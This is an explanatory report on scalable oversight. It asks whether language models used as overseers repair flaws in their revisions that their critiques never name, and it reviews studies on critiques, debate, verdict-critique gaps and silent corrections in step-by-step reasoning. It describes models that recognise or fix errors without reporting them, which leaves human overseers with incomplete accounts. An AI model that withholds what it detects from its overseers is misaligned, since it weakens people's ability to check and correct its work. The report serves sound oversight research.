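# Revision ability versus critique ability in AI models used as overseers

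## Verdicts, critiques and revisions as outputs of an AI overseer

An overseer is a person or model that checks an AI model's output, such as a program, a summary or an answer to a question. It can respond with a verdict on whether the output is flawed, a critique that describes the flaw, or a revised version of the output. A human editor who can correct a mistake can usually also point to it. Whether a language model that can give one of these responses can also give the others is an empirical question, and the answer affects how far people can rely on models to check other models.

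### Why people want models to check models

Developers train many language models partly on human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards those rated highly. The method therefore depends on how accurately people judge the outputs. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors with a median of five years' Python experience spent around fifty minutes per answer and still caught fewer deliberately planted bugs than model critics did. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless. Flaws that raters regularly miss are a particular problem in training, because the model earns as much reward for flawed work that looks right as for correct work.

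Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight, though they don't all define it the same way. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) stressed the scarcity of human attention and asked how to align a model's training with limited human oversight. Bowman and colleagues (2022) wrote of "supervising systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". A reviewer may lack the time to read a program or the ability to understand it, and either problem can occur without the other.

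In software the shortage of hours has already arrived. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events from 718 firms and found that AI agents made coding more productive but created a bottleneck at code review, where review times rose and a larger share of code updates needed revision. Adding a model as reviewer does not obviously clear the backlog. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at one large company and found no correlation between using AI for review and having less difficulty keeping up. (Developers with the worst backlogs may be the ones who turn to AI review first, so the survey does not show that it is useless.)

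Companies nevertheless use model overseers. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, reported that a model reviews every pull request (a proposed set of code changes) inside OpenAI, and that by October 2025 the same system handled more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day. However, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented case of a frontier laboratory using the more elaborate research protocols in production.

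In critique-based oversight, a model is given a question and an answer and describes what is wrong with the answer. A person or a weaker model then uses the critique to help judge the answer.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate, in which two models defend their answers before a judge and each tries to expose the weak points in the other's case. The proposal rests on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

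Both protocols depend on a model describing flaws in words. If a model can repair a flaw but does not name it, the flaw will not appear in the critique or the debate transcript.

### Six tasks and one example

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI language models on six related tasks in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. These tasks are still a convenient way to classify what an overseer can produce. In the table, Q is a question, A is an answer and C is a critique.

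| Original name | Input | Output | Term used here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base task (answering) | Q | A | output, or answer |
| Critiqueability | Q, A | yes or no: does the answer contain flaws? | verdict |
| Critique | Q, A | C | critique |
| Helpfulness | Q, A, C | yes or no: is the critique valid and helpful? | verdict on a critique |
| Conditional refinement | Q, A, C | a new A that addresses C | critique-conditioned revision |
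| Direct refinement | Q, A | a new, better A | direct revision |

The table omits the diff, the set of changes between an original and its revision, because any text-comparison program can compute it without an AI model.

Saunders and colleagues trained one model on all six tasks together so that the model that answers and the model that criticizes would not differ in capability. When such a model does well at one task and badly at another, the difference must come from the tasks or from the training for them.

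One of their examples appears throughout the set. It is a short story about a quiet king who never seems to give orders and does whatever needs doing himself. The story ends with thanks to "king Steve. Minecraft Steve", the default player character in the video game Minecraft. The model is asked to summarize the story's setting. Its answer places the story in a medieval kingdom, calls the king good and active, and mentions a child narrator who wonders why the king is so different from everyone else. It leaves out that the kingdom is in a video game.

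The verdict on this answer is yes, it contains a flaw. The critique is one sentence: "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game." The verdict on that critique is also yes, since the complaint is valid and helpful. The critique-conditioned revision then moves the kingdom into Minecraft in its opening sentence. The direct revision, which the model wrote without any critique to work from, keeps the old summary word for word and tacks a sentence onto the end. Here are both diffs, with a minus sign for removed words and a plus sign for added ones:

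```
Critique-conditioned revision
- a medieval kingdom, where the king is
+ a medieval kingdom in the video game Minecraft. The king is

Direct revision
+ The setting is in a video game.
```

Both revisions remove the flaw, though the direct one does so rather clumsily. The example doesn't show how often this happens, because Saunders and colleagues printed sample revisions only where a human labeler had ranked every revision above the original. When asked for a critique, the model named the missing video game, so this is not an unflagged repair. It would have been one if the model had criticized something else, such as the description of the king, but still added the sentence about the video game in its direct revision.

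Other papers distinguish these outputs less carefully. *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) defines critique ability as "the capacity to identify flaws in model responses to queries". Its benchmark asks the model to write an analysis of a solution and then judge it correct or incorrect, but scores only the judgment. In one example, a solution to a word problem about razors overlooks a buy-one-get-one-free offer, and the critic model spotted this. It would have earned the same mark if it had blamed the solution's handling of a coupon instead and still answered "incorrect". In this report's terms, the benchmark measures verdicts, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can point out specific flaws.

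### What each output gives a person who cannot judge the work alone

A verdict carries one bit. It may be a costly bit, too: Saunders and colleagues remark that people typically spend several minutes on a single comparison between outputs. A model's verdict can be somewhat finer than yes or no, because the probabilities that the model assigns to the two words yield a score:

critiqueability score = Pr[Yes] / (Pr[Yes] + Pr[No])

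A model gave a summary of an article about Mike Pompeo and human rights a score of 0.510, which is about as informative as a coin toss. Its critiques of the summary included a correction of "principals" to "principles". A reader with that critique only has to check one word, while a reader with only the score would have to start over from the article and might still miss the error.

Critiques are useful because confirming a reported flaw is usually easier than finding it. McAleese and colleagues give an example from security. A function should open files only if they are inside a folder named /safedir, and the code checks this by testing whether the file's path begins with "/safedir". The model's critique quoted that line and warned that a user could get around it with a similarly named directory. Many readers would not have thought of this, but once told, they can see that the path of a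 file in /safedir_old also begins with "/safedir". *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) extends this idea with the hypothesis that judging a critique of a critique is even easier than judging the critique.

Irving and colleagues make the point with an analogy from complexity theory. Let H stand for whatever check a limited judge can carry out. If the judge has to answer a question q unaided, the judge's reach is H(q). If a model proposes an answer x and the judge only has to check it, the reach extends to questions of the form

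∃x H(q, x),

that is, some answer passes the check. Now let a second model raise any objection y it likes. The form becomes

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

so that a good answer is one that survives every objection. The judge is no smarter than before, but under the usual assumptions of complexity theory each step widens the set of questions that the judge can settle. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy and do not expect practical systems to reach the theoretical limit.

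Revisions fit awkwardly into this scheme because they supply another x rather than a y, so a judge who could not assess the first x now has two to assess. Saunders and colleagues put training on human-written revisions at the bottom level of the hierarchy, because the person has to be able to produce the better answer. A model-written revision requires less of the person, but any objection to the original remains implicit, and the person has to work it out from what changed.

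Comparing two answers without any arguments can go wrong because the judge may rely on whichever feature is easiest to see. Irving and colleagues give an example of a debate about where to go on vacation. One agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali, and the judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer. The first agent then points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time, and the judge switches to Alaska, at least until the second agent replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.

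A diff has the advantage of being narrower than a choice between Alaska and Bali. In the Minecraft case, it points to a single added sentence, which the reader can check by searching the story for any mention of a game. But the diff doesn't include a reason for the change. The model also wrote another critique-conditioned revision for the same story, which put the kingdom in Minecraft and dropped the word "medieval". The diff doesn't show whether dropping the word was a correction or an accident.

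The training for direct revision may add to the difficulty. Labelers wrote each revision with a critique explaining it, but Saunders and colleagues left the critique out of half of these examples to train the model to revise directly. In the experiments, the team also asked for a revision whether or not the answer had a flaw and gave the model no way to decline, so a diff does not by itself show that anything was wrong. They then used the verdict score to choose between the old version and the new one.

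Critiques have a similar weakness. On the critique task the model had to object even to a perfect answer, and McAleese and colleagues warn that critics sometimes describe bugs that do not exist. The difference is that a false critique makes a claim that someone can refute, provided the judge is capable enough. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that reading a debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas a single adviser who argued for one answer did not help. Results were mixed when the judges were models, so stated arguments do not guarantee better judgment from an AI overseer. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of conventional statistical significance.

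### The question

OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), on self-critique, raised the question of whether models communicate all the problems that they "know about". It compared verdicts with critiques and found that the models were better at recognizing flawed answers than at explaining the flaws. Comparisons between revisions and critiques should be reported separately.

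Take an answer that contains a flaw f. Ask a model for a critique of the answer and, independently, ask the same model for a direct revision. The quantity of interest is

P(the revision removes f | the critique does not flag f).

If a model almost never fixes flaws that its critiques leave out, the diff between the original and the revision adds little to the critique. If it often fixes them, its revisions contain information about flaws that is missing from its critiques.

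A sample from Saunders and colleagues may be such a case. The question asked for the views of the opposing sides in an article about the mayor of Washington, D.C. The model's answer included the local Black Lives Matter chapter's criticism of the mayor but not the mayor's own position. Both critiques printed with the answer were about the absence of Donald Trump's views. The direct revision also left out Trump's views, but it added the mayor's position that the streets belong to the city and that troops there should have had identification. If the missing position counts as a flaw, the model repaired something that neither critique had flagged. However, this is one case from a set of successful revisions, and a third critique might well have identified the omission.

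Even a high probability would solve only part of the problem, because the definition takes f as given and a working overseer does not know f. The overseer has an answer, perhaps a critique that misses the point, and a diff that may mix a repair with rewording and new mistakes. Revising a sound answer also produces a diff, so to use the diff as a warning, the overseer needs some way to tell which changes to examine more closely.

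## How to measure whether a model repairs what it does not flag

To measure how often a model repairs flaws that its critiques miss, an experimenter needs outputs with known flaws. The experimenter can plant these flaws. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) reconstructed experiment proposals from published machine-learning papers and added a methodological flaw to a copy of each, usually by changing about 2% of the text. They estimated from a human check that 86% of their 1,858 items were valid. In the rest, the planted change may not be a flaw, so a critic may be right not to mention it.

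### The four-cell table

The experimenter asks the model for a critique of each flawed output and, in a separate conversation, for a direct revision. The conversations have to be separate because a model that has just written a critique will revise with that critique in view. Each output then falls into one of four cells. Here are invented results for 1,000 outputs:

| | Revision removes the flaw | Revision leaves the flaw | Total |
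|---|---|---|---|
| Critique flags the flaw | 480 | 120 | 600 |
| Critique does not flag the flaw | 120 | 280 | 400 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The quantity of interest comes from the second row:

P(repaired | flawed, not flagged) = 120 / 400 = 30%

The totals alone would not show how many flaws the model repairs without flagging. This model flags 600 flaws and repairs 600, so its two abilities look equal, but 120 of those repairs are of flaws it did not flag. With the same totals, that number could be anything from 0 to 400. The experimenter therefore has to record, for every output, both whether the model flagged the flaw and whether it repaired it.

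### Would a fresh answer have avoided the flaw?

A model can remove a flaw without noticing it, by solving the problem again. To check for this, the experimenter gives the model only the question and asks for a fresh answer. Suppose revision removes the flaw in 30% of the 400 unflagged cases, and the fresh answer avoids it in 100 of them, or 25%. Revision is then only 5 points better, and only that difference has to be explained by sensitivity to the flaw. An overseer could get most of the benefit by comparing the original with a second, independent answer.

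This comparison should also go item by item. Both rows below have 120 repairs by revision and 100 flaws avoided by a fresh answer:

| | Both succeed | Only the revision | Only the fresh answer | Neither | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large overlap | 90 | 30 | 10 | 270 | 0.002 |
| Small overlap | 30 | 90 | 70 | 210 | 0.13 |

The p-values come from an exact McNemar test, which excludes the items where both methods did equally well and calculates how likely a fair coin would be to split the rest at least as unevenly. A split of 30 to 10 would be unlikely by chance, but 90 to 70 could plausibly be luck. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) estimates that the margin of error is also wider by a factor of about √2 when the methods' results are not matched question by question.

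*One Scale, Four Texts* (2026) uses the McNemar test to study published grading schemes. Some schemes have gaps, where no category applies, or overlaps, where several do. If a model reports a single category anyway, the study calls this a "silent repair". Several test items can probe the same defect, so the study's main unit is the defect. One of its hypotheses held when counted by item but was inconclusive when counted by defect. Researchers should likewise be careful about treating ten outputs with the same bug as ten independent cases.

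Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, ran the fresh-answer comparison on 709 multiple-choice mathematics questions, with ten runs for each of five models. None of the models did significantly better by revising its answer than by answering again from scratch, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly worse. Still, the models changed wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. They were somewhat sensitive to their errors but often replaced one wrong answer with another.

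A model may have noticed a flaw even if its revision is no better than a fresh answer, because seeing the old answer can also make it less likely to reach the right one. When Tao and colleagues told Llama-3.1-405B which of its answers were wrong, it corrected 16.8% of them, while guessing at random among the three remaining options would have corrected 33.3%. The 5 points in the example are best read as the part of the repair rate that solving the problem again cannot explain, and the true effect of noticing the flaw could be larger.

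*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) found that whether repairing a program works better than writing a new one depends on the model, although the models could see error messages while making repairs.

Planted flaws cause a different difficulty. A freshly written experiment proposal will rarely contain the particular mistake planted in the old one, so it will avoid that mistake almost every time without the model having repaired anything. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in models' reasoning and looked for cases where the reasoning stayed wrong but the final answer was right. To test whether the models were just solving the problem again, they hid the question and left only the corrupted reasoning. The models still recovered in some cases, and they also recovered on some newly made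 problems that they could not have memorized.

### Giving critique and revision the same chance

A single critique is a noisy measure of what a model can flag, because the model may name a different flaw when asked again. Suppose a first critique misses the flaw in 400 outputs and a second critique flags it in 120 of them. If revision also repairs 120, it has revealed no more than the second critique did. The experiment should therefore give both tasks the same number of attempts and compare the revisions of those 400 outputs with the second critiques of them.

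The comparison also depends on how many flaws each critique may list. A revision can change twenty things at once, whereas Saunders and colleagues asked for one flaw per critique. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) planted errors in scientific papers to create 713 test cases and let models return up to ten suspicious passages for each, ranked by importance. GPT-5's first passage contained the planted error in 9.0% of cases, but one of its top ten did in 39.1%. A critic limited to one complaint would leave unflagged many flaws that it ranked lower.

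If revision is optional, a low repair rate may mean that the model cannot repair the flaw or that it never tried. Mirzaei tested Reflexion, a method in which a model tries again only if it judges its first answer to be wrong. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, judged all of its answers correct and never tried again, so Mirzaei added a version that forced it to.

Forcing a model to revise can make its answers worse. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) gave 11 models five different revision instructions while holding their initial answers fixed. More forceful instructions to switch answers added more harmful changes than helpful ones. When Tao and colleagues told models to revise only if they identified a specific error, revisions became much rarer. That prompt may be sensible for everyday use, but in this experiment it would tell the model to repair only the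 flaws it had found. The simplest solution is to require the reviser to revise every output if the critic has to object to every output.

The critic and the reviser should also be the same model with the same limit on reasoning. A reviser writes a whole new answer, while a critic may write one sentence, so an apparent difference in ability could come from the extra computation. Mirzaei counted every token that each method generated, including critiques and checks, and compared it with repeated sampling that used the same number of tokens. None of the seven methods was reliably better. If the model reasons before it responds, the reasoning that precedes the revision is also worth reading, because the model may have named the flaw there instead of in the critique the overseer asked for.

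The critique and revision prompts should attribute the output to the same source. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that, on one set of mathematics problems, models produced 179.5% more correction markers (words such as "Wait" that often precede a correction) in response to external errors than to errors in their own output. An experiment that asked for a critique of "your answer" but a revision of "a student's answer" could therefore produce a gap caused by the difference in source rather than by a difference between critique and revision.

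Finally, the test set needs sound outputs as well as flawed ones. *M-GATE* (2026) tested models on deliberately difficult sentences, half of them grammatical and half not. On average the models flagged 44% of the faulty sentences and 46% of the sound ones, which gives little sign that they could tell the two apart. They did much better on ordinary sentences. Tests of revision need sound outputs too, because a model that rewrites everything will remove some flaws by accident. Its changes to sound outputs show how much it rewrites regardless of flaws, and how often that does damage.

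### Deciding whether a critique names the flaw

Counting any complaint as a flag would not work, because models asked for a critique nearly always raise some concern. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a model judge sorted reviews of flawed claims into those that identified the specific flaw, those that raised some other concern and those that raised none. A human independently labeled 100 of the reviews, and neither the human nor the judge ever used the last label.

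The human and the judge agreed on 95 of the 100 reviews. In the other five, the human counted the flaw as identified and the judge did not. A strict judge like this slightly understates how well models critique, which is tolerable if one only wants to measure critique ability. But if it puts flagged flaws in the unflagged row of the four-cell table, and models repair those flaws more often, it overstates the rate of unflagged repair. The five reviews were about 8% of those the judge put in the "other concern" group. If 8% of the 400 unflagged outputs in the example were really flagged, and the model repaired 80% of them as it did in the first row, the correct figure would be 94 out of 368, or about 26% instead of 30%. The difference is nearly as large as the 5-point advantage over a fresh answer.

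Xi and colleagues use text matching. The model quotes passages that it believes contain the error, and a program compares each quoted passage y with each passage x known to be affected by the error:

similarity(x, y) = 1 − (word edits needed to turn x into y) / (words in the longer passage)

The program also scores every run of consecutive sentences within either passage and keeps the highest score, so a quotation can match even if it is longer or shorter than the flawed passage. The error counts as found if the score exceeds 0.5 or a model judge decides that the passages correspond. Xi and colleagues limit the number and length of the quotations, since otherwise a model could succeed by quoting the whole paper. On 253 cases where two human annotators agreed, the automatic rule matched their decision 246 times.

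The rule's weakness is that it checks only which text a critic quotes, not what the critic says is wrong with it. In the earlier example of a function that was supposed to open files only inside /safedir, a critic that quoted the faulty line and complained about a variable name would get credit for finding the security hole. The threshold is also fairly lenient. "Algorithm A is better than B" and "algorithm B is better than A" differ in two words out of six, so their similarity is 0.67 and they match. Some flaws are also omissions with no text to quote, such as the summary's failure to mention the video game Minecraft.

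Scoring more features does not necessarily help. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) awards three points for the correct line number, plus points for shared keywords and the type of error. A match requires only two points, so a wrong explanation attached to the right line still passes.

A judge that has a description of the flaw can check whether a model's stated reason identifies it. Ebadian and colleagues gave a model judge their hidden description and another model's explanation of its choice, and the judge decided whether the explanation caught the flaw, partly identified it or missed it. This method suits the four-cell table better than text matching, provided people check a sample of the decisions. The judge also needs a rule for what counts as a repair. A revision can remove a false sentence by deleting the whole paragraph, and a fresh answer can avoid it by never raising the subject.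 The same rule should apply to revisions and fresh answers.

### Putting the abilities on one scale

The four-cell table requires a known flaw in each output. Saunders and colleagues compare generation, discrimination (giving verdicts) and critique using only people's judgments of the quality of finished answers and the severity of critiques. The model writes N answers to the same question, and each ability is used to choose among them. The last row of the table is a possible addition.

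| Ability | Which of the N answers to keep |
|---|---|
| Generation (G) | any one, at random |
| Discrimination (D) | the one that the model's verdict score rates least likely to be flawed |
| Critique (C) | the one whose critique a human judges to be the least severe, counting invalid critiques as harmless |
| Revision (R) | the one whose diff, in a human's judgment, fixes the least serious flaw |

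For their main results they used N = 2. One of their measures is how often labelers prefer the chosen answer to an ordinary sample from the model. Choosing at random gives 50%. The highest possible score is

1 − 1/(2N),

or 75% for two answers, because half of the time the better answer is the ordinary sample itself, and a tie counts as half a win.

The gap between D and C estimates how much the model can recognize but cannot explain to a person, and its size and direction vary from task to task. Since all the candidates answer the same question, a model can't score well just by knowing which questions are hard. C has one advantage over D because a human rejects the invalid critiques. The model can therefore raise complaints it has little confidence in, which can push C above D on easy tasks.

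Saunders and colleagues did not include revision in this comparison. Scoring the revised answers would not put revision on the same scale, because a revision can be better than every candidate. If half of the original answers are correct, a perfect choice between two independent ones is correct 75% of the time. A reviser that repairs 60% of the wrong answers and damages none of the right ones reaches 80%. Having a person use the diffs to choose between the original answers, as in the last row, avoids this problem. The difference between R and C would then show how much more the person learns from the diffs than from the critiques, and would reflect any difficulty in understanding a diff.

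R and C are still averages, so they could be equal even if the diffs and the critiques revealed entirely different flaws. Similarly, the totals in the four-cell table were equal even though 120 repairs were unflagged.

### Why a correct revision is no proof of a good critique

Some benchmarks avoid the matching problem by scoring the correction that follows a critique. *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), for instance, has a model write a critique and a correction together and scores the critique by whether the corrected answer is right. This is equivalent to adding up the first column of the four-cell table. With the repairs in the example, the model would score 60%, and its 120 unflagged repairs would count as successful critiques. A model that flagged all 600 flaws it repaired would get the same score.

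The problem also affects training. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) selects critiques for training only if they are followed by a correct revision and pass a separate check for relevance and usefulness, because a vague or irrelevant critique can also precede a correct revision. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) rewards a critic according to how often the revised answers are preferable to the original. If the revising model can repair a flaw without help, a vague critique gets as high a reward as a precise one, so the reward does little to train the critic to name the flaw.

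## Evidence that models repair flaws without reporting them

A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 on code, translation, grammar, factual text and proofs found no experiment that collects separate critiques and revisions from one model, as the four-cell table requires. The evidence comes from studies designed to answer other questions, and most fill only part of the table.

### Explanations and fixes written together

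The closest design comes from research on code review. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) gave six models short Python and Java programs, 612 of them buggy, and asked for a verdict, an explanation and a fix in a single answer. One buggy function was supposed to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Claude Haiku's explanation traced the computation from gcd(35, 21) to gcd(14, 21) and showed that the next step would be gcd(14, 21) again. Its fix made the remainder the second argument, and the function then returned 7.

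That example belongs in the cell for flaws that a model both flags and repairs, and so do nearly all the others. The models correctly rejected buggy programs in 3,643 reviews. Model judges found that 99.5% of the explanations identified the planted defect, and 3,391 of the fixes (93.1%) passed the tests. These totals leave little room in the other cells:

| | Fix passes the tests | Fix fails | Total |
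|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation identifies the defect | at least 3,373 | at least 234 | about 3,625 |
| Explanation does not identify it | at most 18 | at most 18 | about 18 |
| Total | 3,391 | 252 | 3,643 |

Models identified a defect but failed to repair it at least 13 times as often as they repaired a defect without identifying it. The true ratio may be higher, because only 85.1% of the fixes passed on the two strictest test suites.

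Unflagged repair could still be common on harder material. These programs were so easy that the models missed almost nothing. They accepted about 30 buggy programs as correct, and those reviews supplied no fixes to test. Adding the 18 reviews in the second row gives fewer than 50 unflagged flaws. Even if the models could have repaired all of them, unflagged repairs would make up only about 1.3% of the reviews. But fewer than 50 cases across six models are too few to show whether revision removes a high or low share of unflagged flaws, which is the quantity of interest.

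Asking for everything in one answer probably also hides some unflagged repairs, because a model that discovers a bug while working out the fix can then mention it in the explanation. It would not have that chance if an overseer asked only for a critique.

If writing a fix exposes bugs that a plain verdict misses, models should accept fewer buggy programs when they also have to fix what they reject. Two studies provide an indirect test. Farrag's models accepted 1.0% of the buggy programs when asked for only a verdict and 0.8% when also asked for an explanation and a fix, a difference that could easily be chance. Jin and Chen, whose study Farrag replicated, had tested earlier models with more room for improvement. With the longer request, those models accepted fewer buggy programs (7.9%, down from 11.5%) but rejected more programs labeled correct (60.7%, up from 41.9%). The added tasks seem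 to have made them more likely to reject code in general, with little sign that they became better at telling good code from bad.

Some better candidates for unflagged repair turned up by accident. Farrag examined the supposedly correct programs that at least one model had rejected and found previously unknown defects in 39 of them. For 29 of these, a model that rejected the program had identified the defect. For the other ten, the models that rejected the program cited a different problem, but some of their fixes may have removed the real defect too. The benchmark's makers had also missed these defects, which makes them more like the flaws an overseer most needs to catch.

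### Revising with and without a critique

A model that can use what it detects about a flaw without putting it into words should revise about as well without a critique as with one. Two studies from 2022 compared revisions made with and without critiques, but they measured average revision quality and did not track individual flaws, so their results can't be entered in the table.

Saunders and colleagues had models revise their own summaries and measured how often labelers preferred the revision to the original. For critique-conditioned revision, the model wrote several critiques and revised its summary in response to the one it scored as most helpful. For direct revision, it wrote either one revision or eight, and when it wrote eight, it kept the one least likely to be flawed according to its verdict score. For comparison, the model also wrote eight new summaries and chose among them in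 the same way.

Direct revision and critique-conditioned revision both improved on the original for the larger models and did little for the smaller ones. Critique-conditioned revision beat a single direct revision only when the model could choose the best of several critiques. Choosing the best of eight direct revisions looked stronger still, but the results were noisy, and Saunders and colleagues say only that it "possibly outperforms" revising with critiques.

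An ordinary critique, then, gave the reviser no clear advantage. This could have happened in two ways. The critique may have named a flaw that the model would have repaired anyway. Or the critique may have missed the important problem, while the direct revision repaired a flaw it didn't mention. Only the second case involves unflagged repair, but the labelers' average preference could be the same in both.

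The strong result for the best of eight direct revisions is also hard to interpret. The study used the verdict score to choose among the revisions, so a model that made eight haphazard changes and then recognized a lucky one would do well without ever identifying the original flaw. A direct revision can also improve several things at once, while each critique in this study named a single flaw.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) tested the value of critiques on harmful answers. The method trains a model to be harmless using a short list of written principles in place of human labels. The model answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful response, criticizes its answer under one of the principles, and rewrites it. In one example, a user asked for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommended an app. In its critique, the model said that hacking the wifi would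 invade the neighbor's privacy and might be illegal. It then rewrote its answer to advise against the hacking for the same reasons.

To test whether the critique was necessary, Bai and colleagues asked for revisions without one. A separate model, trained on human judgments of harmlessness, scored the results. Small models' revisions were more harmless when the models wrote a critique first. For large models, the text reports no noticeable difference, while the graph's caption calls critiques "always slightly better", so any benefit was small.

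Bai and colleagues also read samples from their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters. Its critiques were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated, and its revisions were still generally less harmful than the original responses. An inaccurate critique followed by a good revision counts as unflagged repair if the critique missed the flaw altogether. An overstated critique doesn't count, because it identifies the right problem but exaggerates it. Bai and colleagues did not count how many critiques were of each kind.

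Harmful answers are also unusually easy to repair without a diagnosis. The model's instructions for the revision were to remove "any and all harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal content", and the prompts had been chosen because they tended to elicit such content. Whatever its critique said, a model could remove everything wrong with the original answer by declining to help with the wifi, whereas no generic response like a refusal would fix an arbitrary bug in a program.

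A bad critique can also make an answer worse. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes a reviewing model that rejected a correct answer of 17 to a geometry problem about circles. It supported its objection with an irrelevant theorem, and the model that had solved the problem complied and changed the answer to 7. The example was chosen for its clarity, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Bai and colleagues' model, by contrast, often improved its answer despite a false critique. The request in the wifi case made the right direction for the revision obvious, whereas the reviser in the geometry problem would have had to be confident in its own solution.

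Bai and colleagues kept the critiques in their main experiments, even though large models hardly needed them, partly because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent. The inaccurate critiques are a problem for that purpose, because a reader who relied on them to understand what was wrong with an answer would sometimes learn less than they could from the revision.

### Verdicts that go beyond critiques

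The better-known result from Saunders and colleagues is the gap between discrimination and critique, which is positive when a model's verdict score picks out better answers than its critiques do. The gap was positive for summaries. Across the five models that Saunders and colleagues trained, it stayed about the same as the models improved, so greater capability alone did not bring the critiques level with the verdicts. On the simpler artificial tasks the results went both ways:

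| Task | What a valid critique contains | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizing part of a text | a flaw in the summary | positive |
| 3-SAT (choosing true or false for each variable in a logical formula) | a clause that the answer fails to satisfy | positive |
| Adding two six-digit numbers | a wrong digit and its correct value | negative |
| RACE (multiple-choice questions about a passage) | a question answered wrongly and the correct choice | negative |

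In 3-SAT, for instance, an answer that sets *g* to true and both *f* and *a* to false violates the clause "not *g*, or *f*, or *a*". A critique only has to quote that clause to show the error, and anyone can check it in seconds. The models' verdicts were still more useful than their critiques.

The two negative gaps occurred on the tasks where a valid critique has to include the correction. For the sum 505579 + 900050, where the model answered 1505629, a valid critique is that the sixth digit from the right should be 4. Flagging a flaw on such a task is practically the same as repairing it, which leaves little room for unflagged repair. But four tasks are too few to establish a pattern, and the negative gaps may only reflect the critic's advantage of having its invalid critiques filtered out. That advantage is likely to matter most where the critic has only a few possible critiques to try.

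Even a positive gap doesn't show that the model detected a particular flaw. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might recognize a labeler's writing style in a summary and have learned that this labeler's summaries tend to have problems. Its verdict would then be better than chance, but it wouldn't be based on a specific flaw that a critique could name or a revision could repair.

The comparison did not include revisions, so it provides no data for any of the four cells and is only indirect evidence about unflagged repair. On summaries and 3-SAT, the models' critiques left out some of what influenced their verdicts, and a revision could in principle use what was left out.

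### Silent corrections in written reasoning

Models sometimes repair errors without comment when they reason step by step. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) collected correct solutions that three models had written to arithmetic word problems. In each solution, they changed a number in an important step, deleted everything after it and let the same model continue from the error.

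Yee and colleagues gave a model a problem about how much wine a 10-acre farm can produce if each acre yields 5 tons of grapes. They changed the 5 to a 7 in the middle of the solution. In its next sentence, the model multiplied 10 acres by 5 tons, and it reached the right answer without mentioning the 7.

Repairs like this can also be incomplete. In another problem, Samantha has $125 and Daisy has $50 more. Yee and colleagues changed Samantha's amount to $123 in both places where it appeared. When the model added up everyone's money, it used the correct $125 for Samantha but $173 for Daisy, which it had just calculated from the wrong amount. The final answer was off by $2, and the model didn't explain why Samantha had two different amounts.

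Three annotators read the continuations and recorded whether the model reached the right answer and whether the text showed how. These are the results for GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, when the planted number was too high by 1 or by 101:

| Model | Size of error | Recovered | Correction visible in the text | No visible correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1 | 79% | 51% | 28% |
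| GPT-4 | 101 | 98% | 81% | 17% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1 | 68% | 3% | 65% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 101 | 90% | 2% | 88% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1 | 32% | 3% | 29% |
| Llama 3 70B | 101 | 79% | 7% | 72% |

GPT-4 usually made its corrections visible, while almost all of Claude 3 Opus's corrections were silent. Larger errors made all three models more likely to recover, but they made silent corrections less common only for GPT-4.

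The last column understates how often the models repaired an error without flagging it. Yee and colleagues counted a correction as visible if the model redid the calculation or wrote the right number straight after the wrong one, even if it never mentioned the mistake. Under the stricter definition of a flag used here, corrections that don't mention the mistake would be unflagged.

Telling Claude 3 Opus to look for errors helped only a little. Adding "being careful to notice and fix any mistakes" to the prompt raised its visible corrections on GSM8K from 3% to 16% of cases, but it still corrected errors silently in another 61%. Adding typos to the preceding text had a much larger effect on recovery. When Yee and colleagues replaced ten characters at random, as if someone had typed the text carelessly, Claude's recovery rate rose from 70% to 99%, but almost all of the additional corrections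 were silent.

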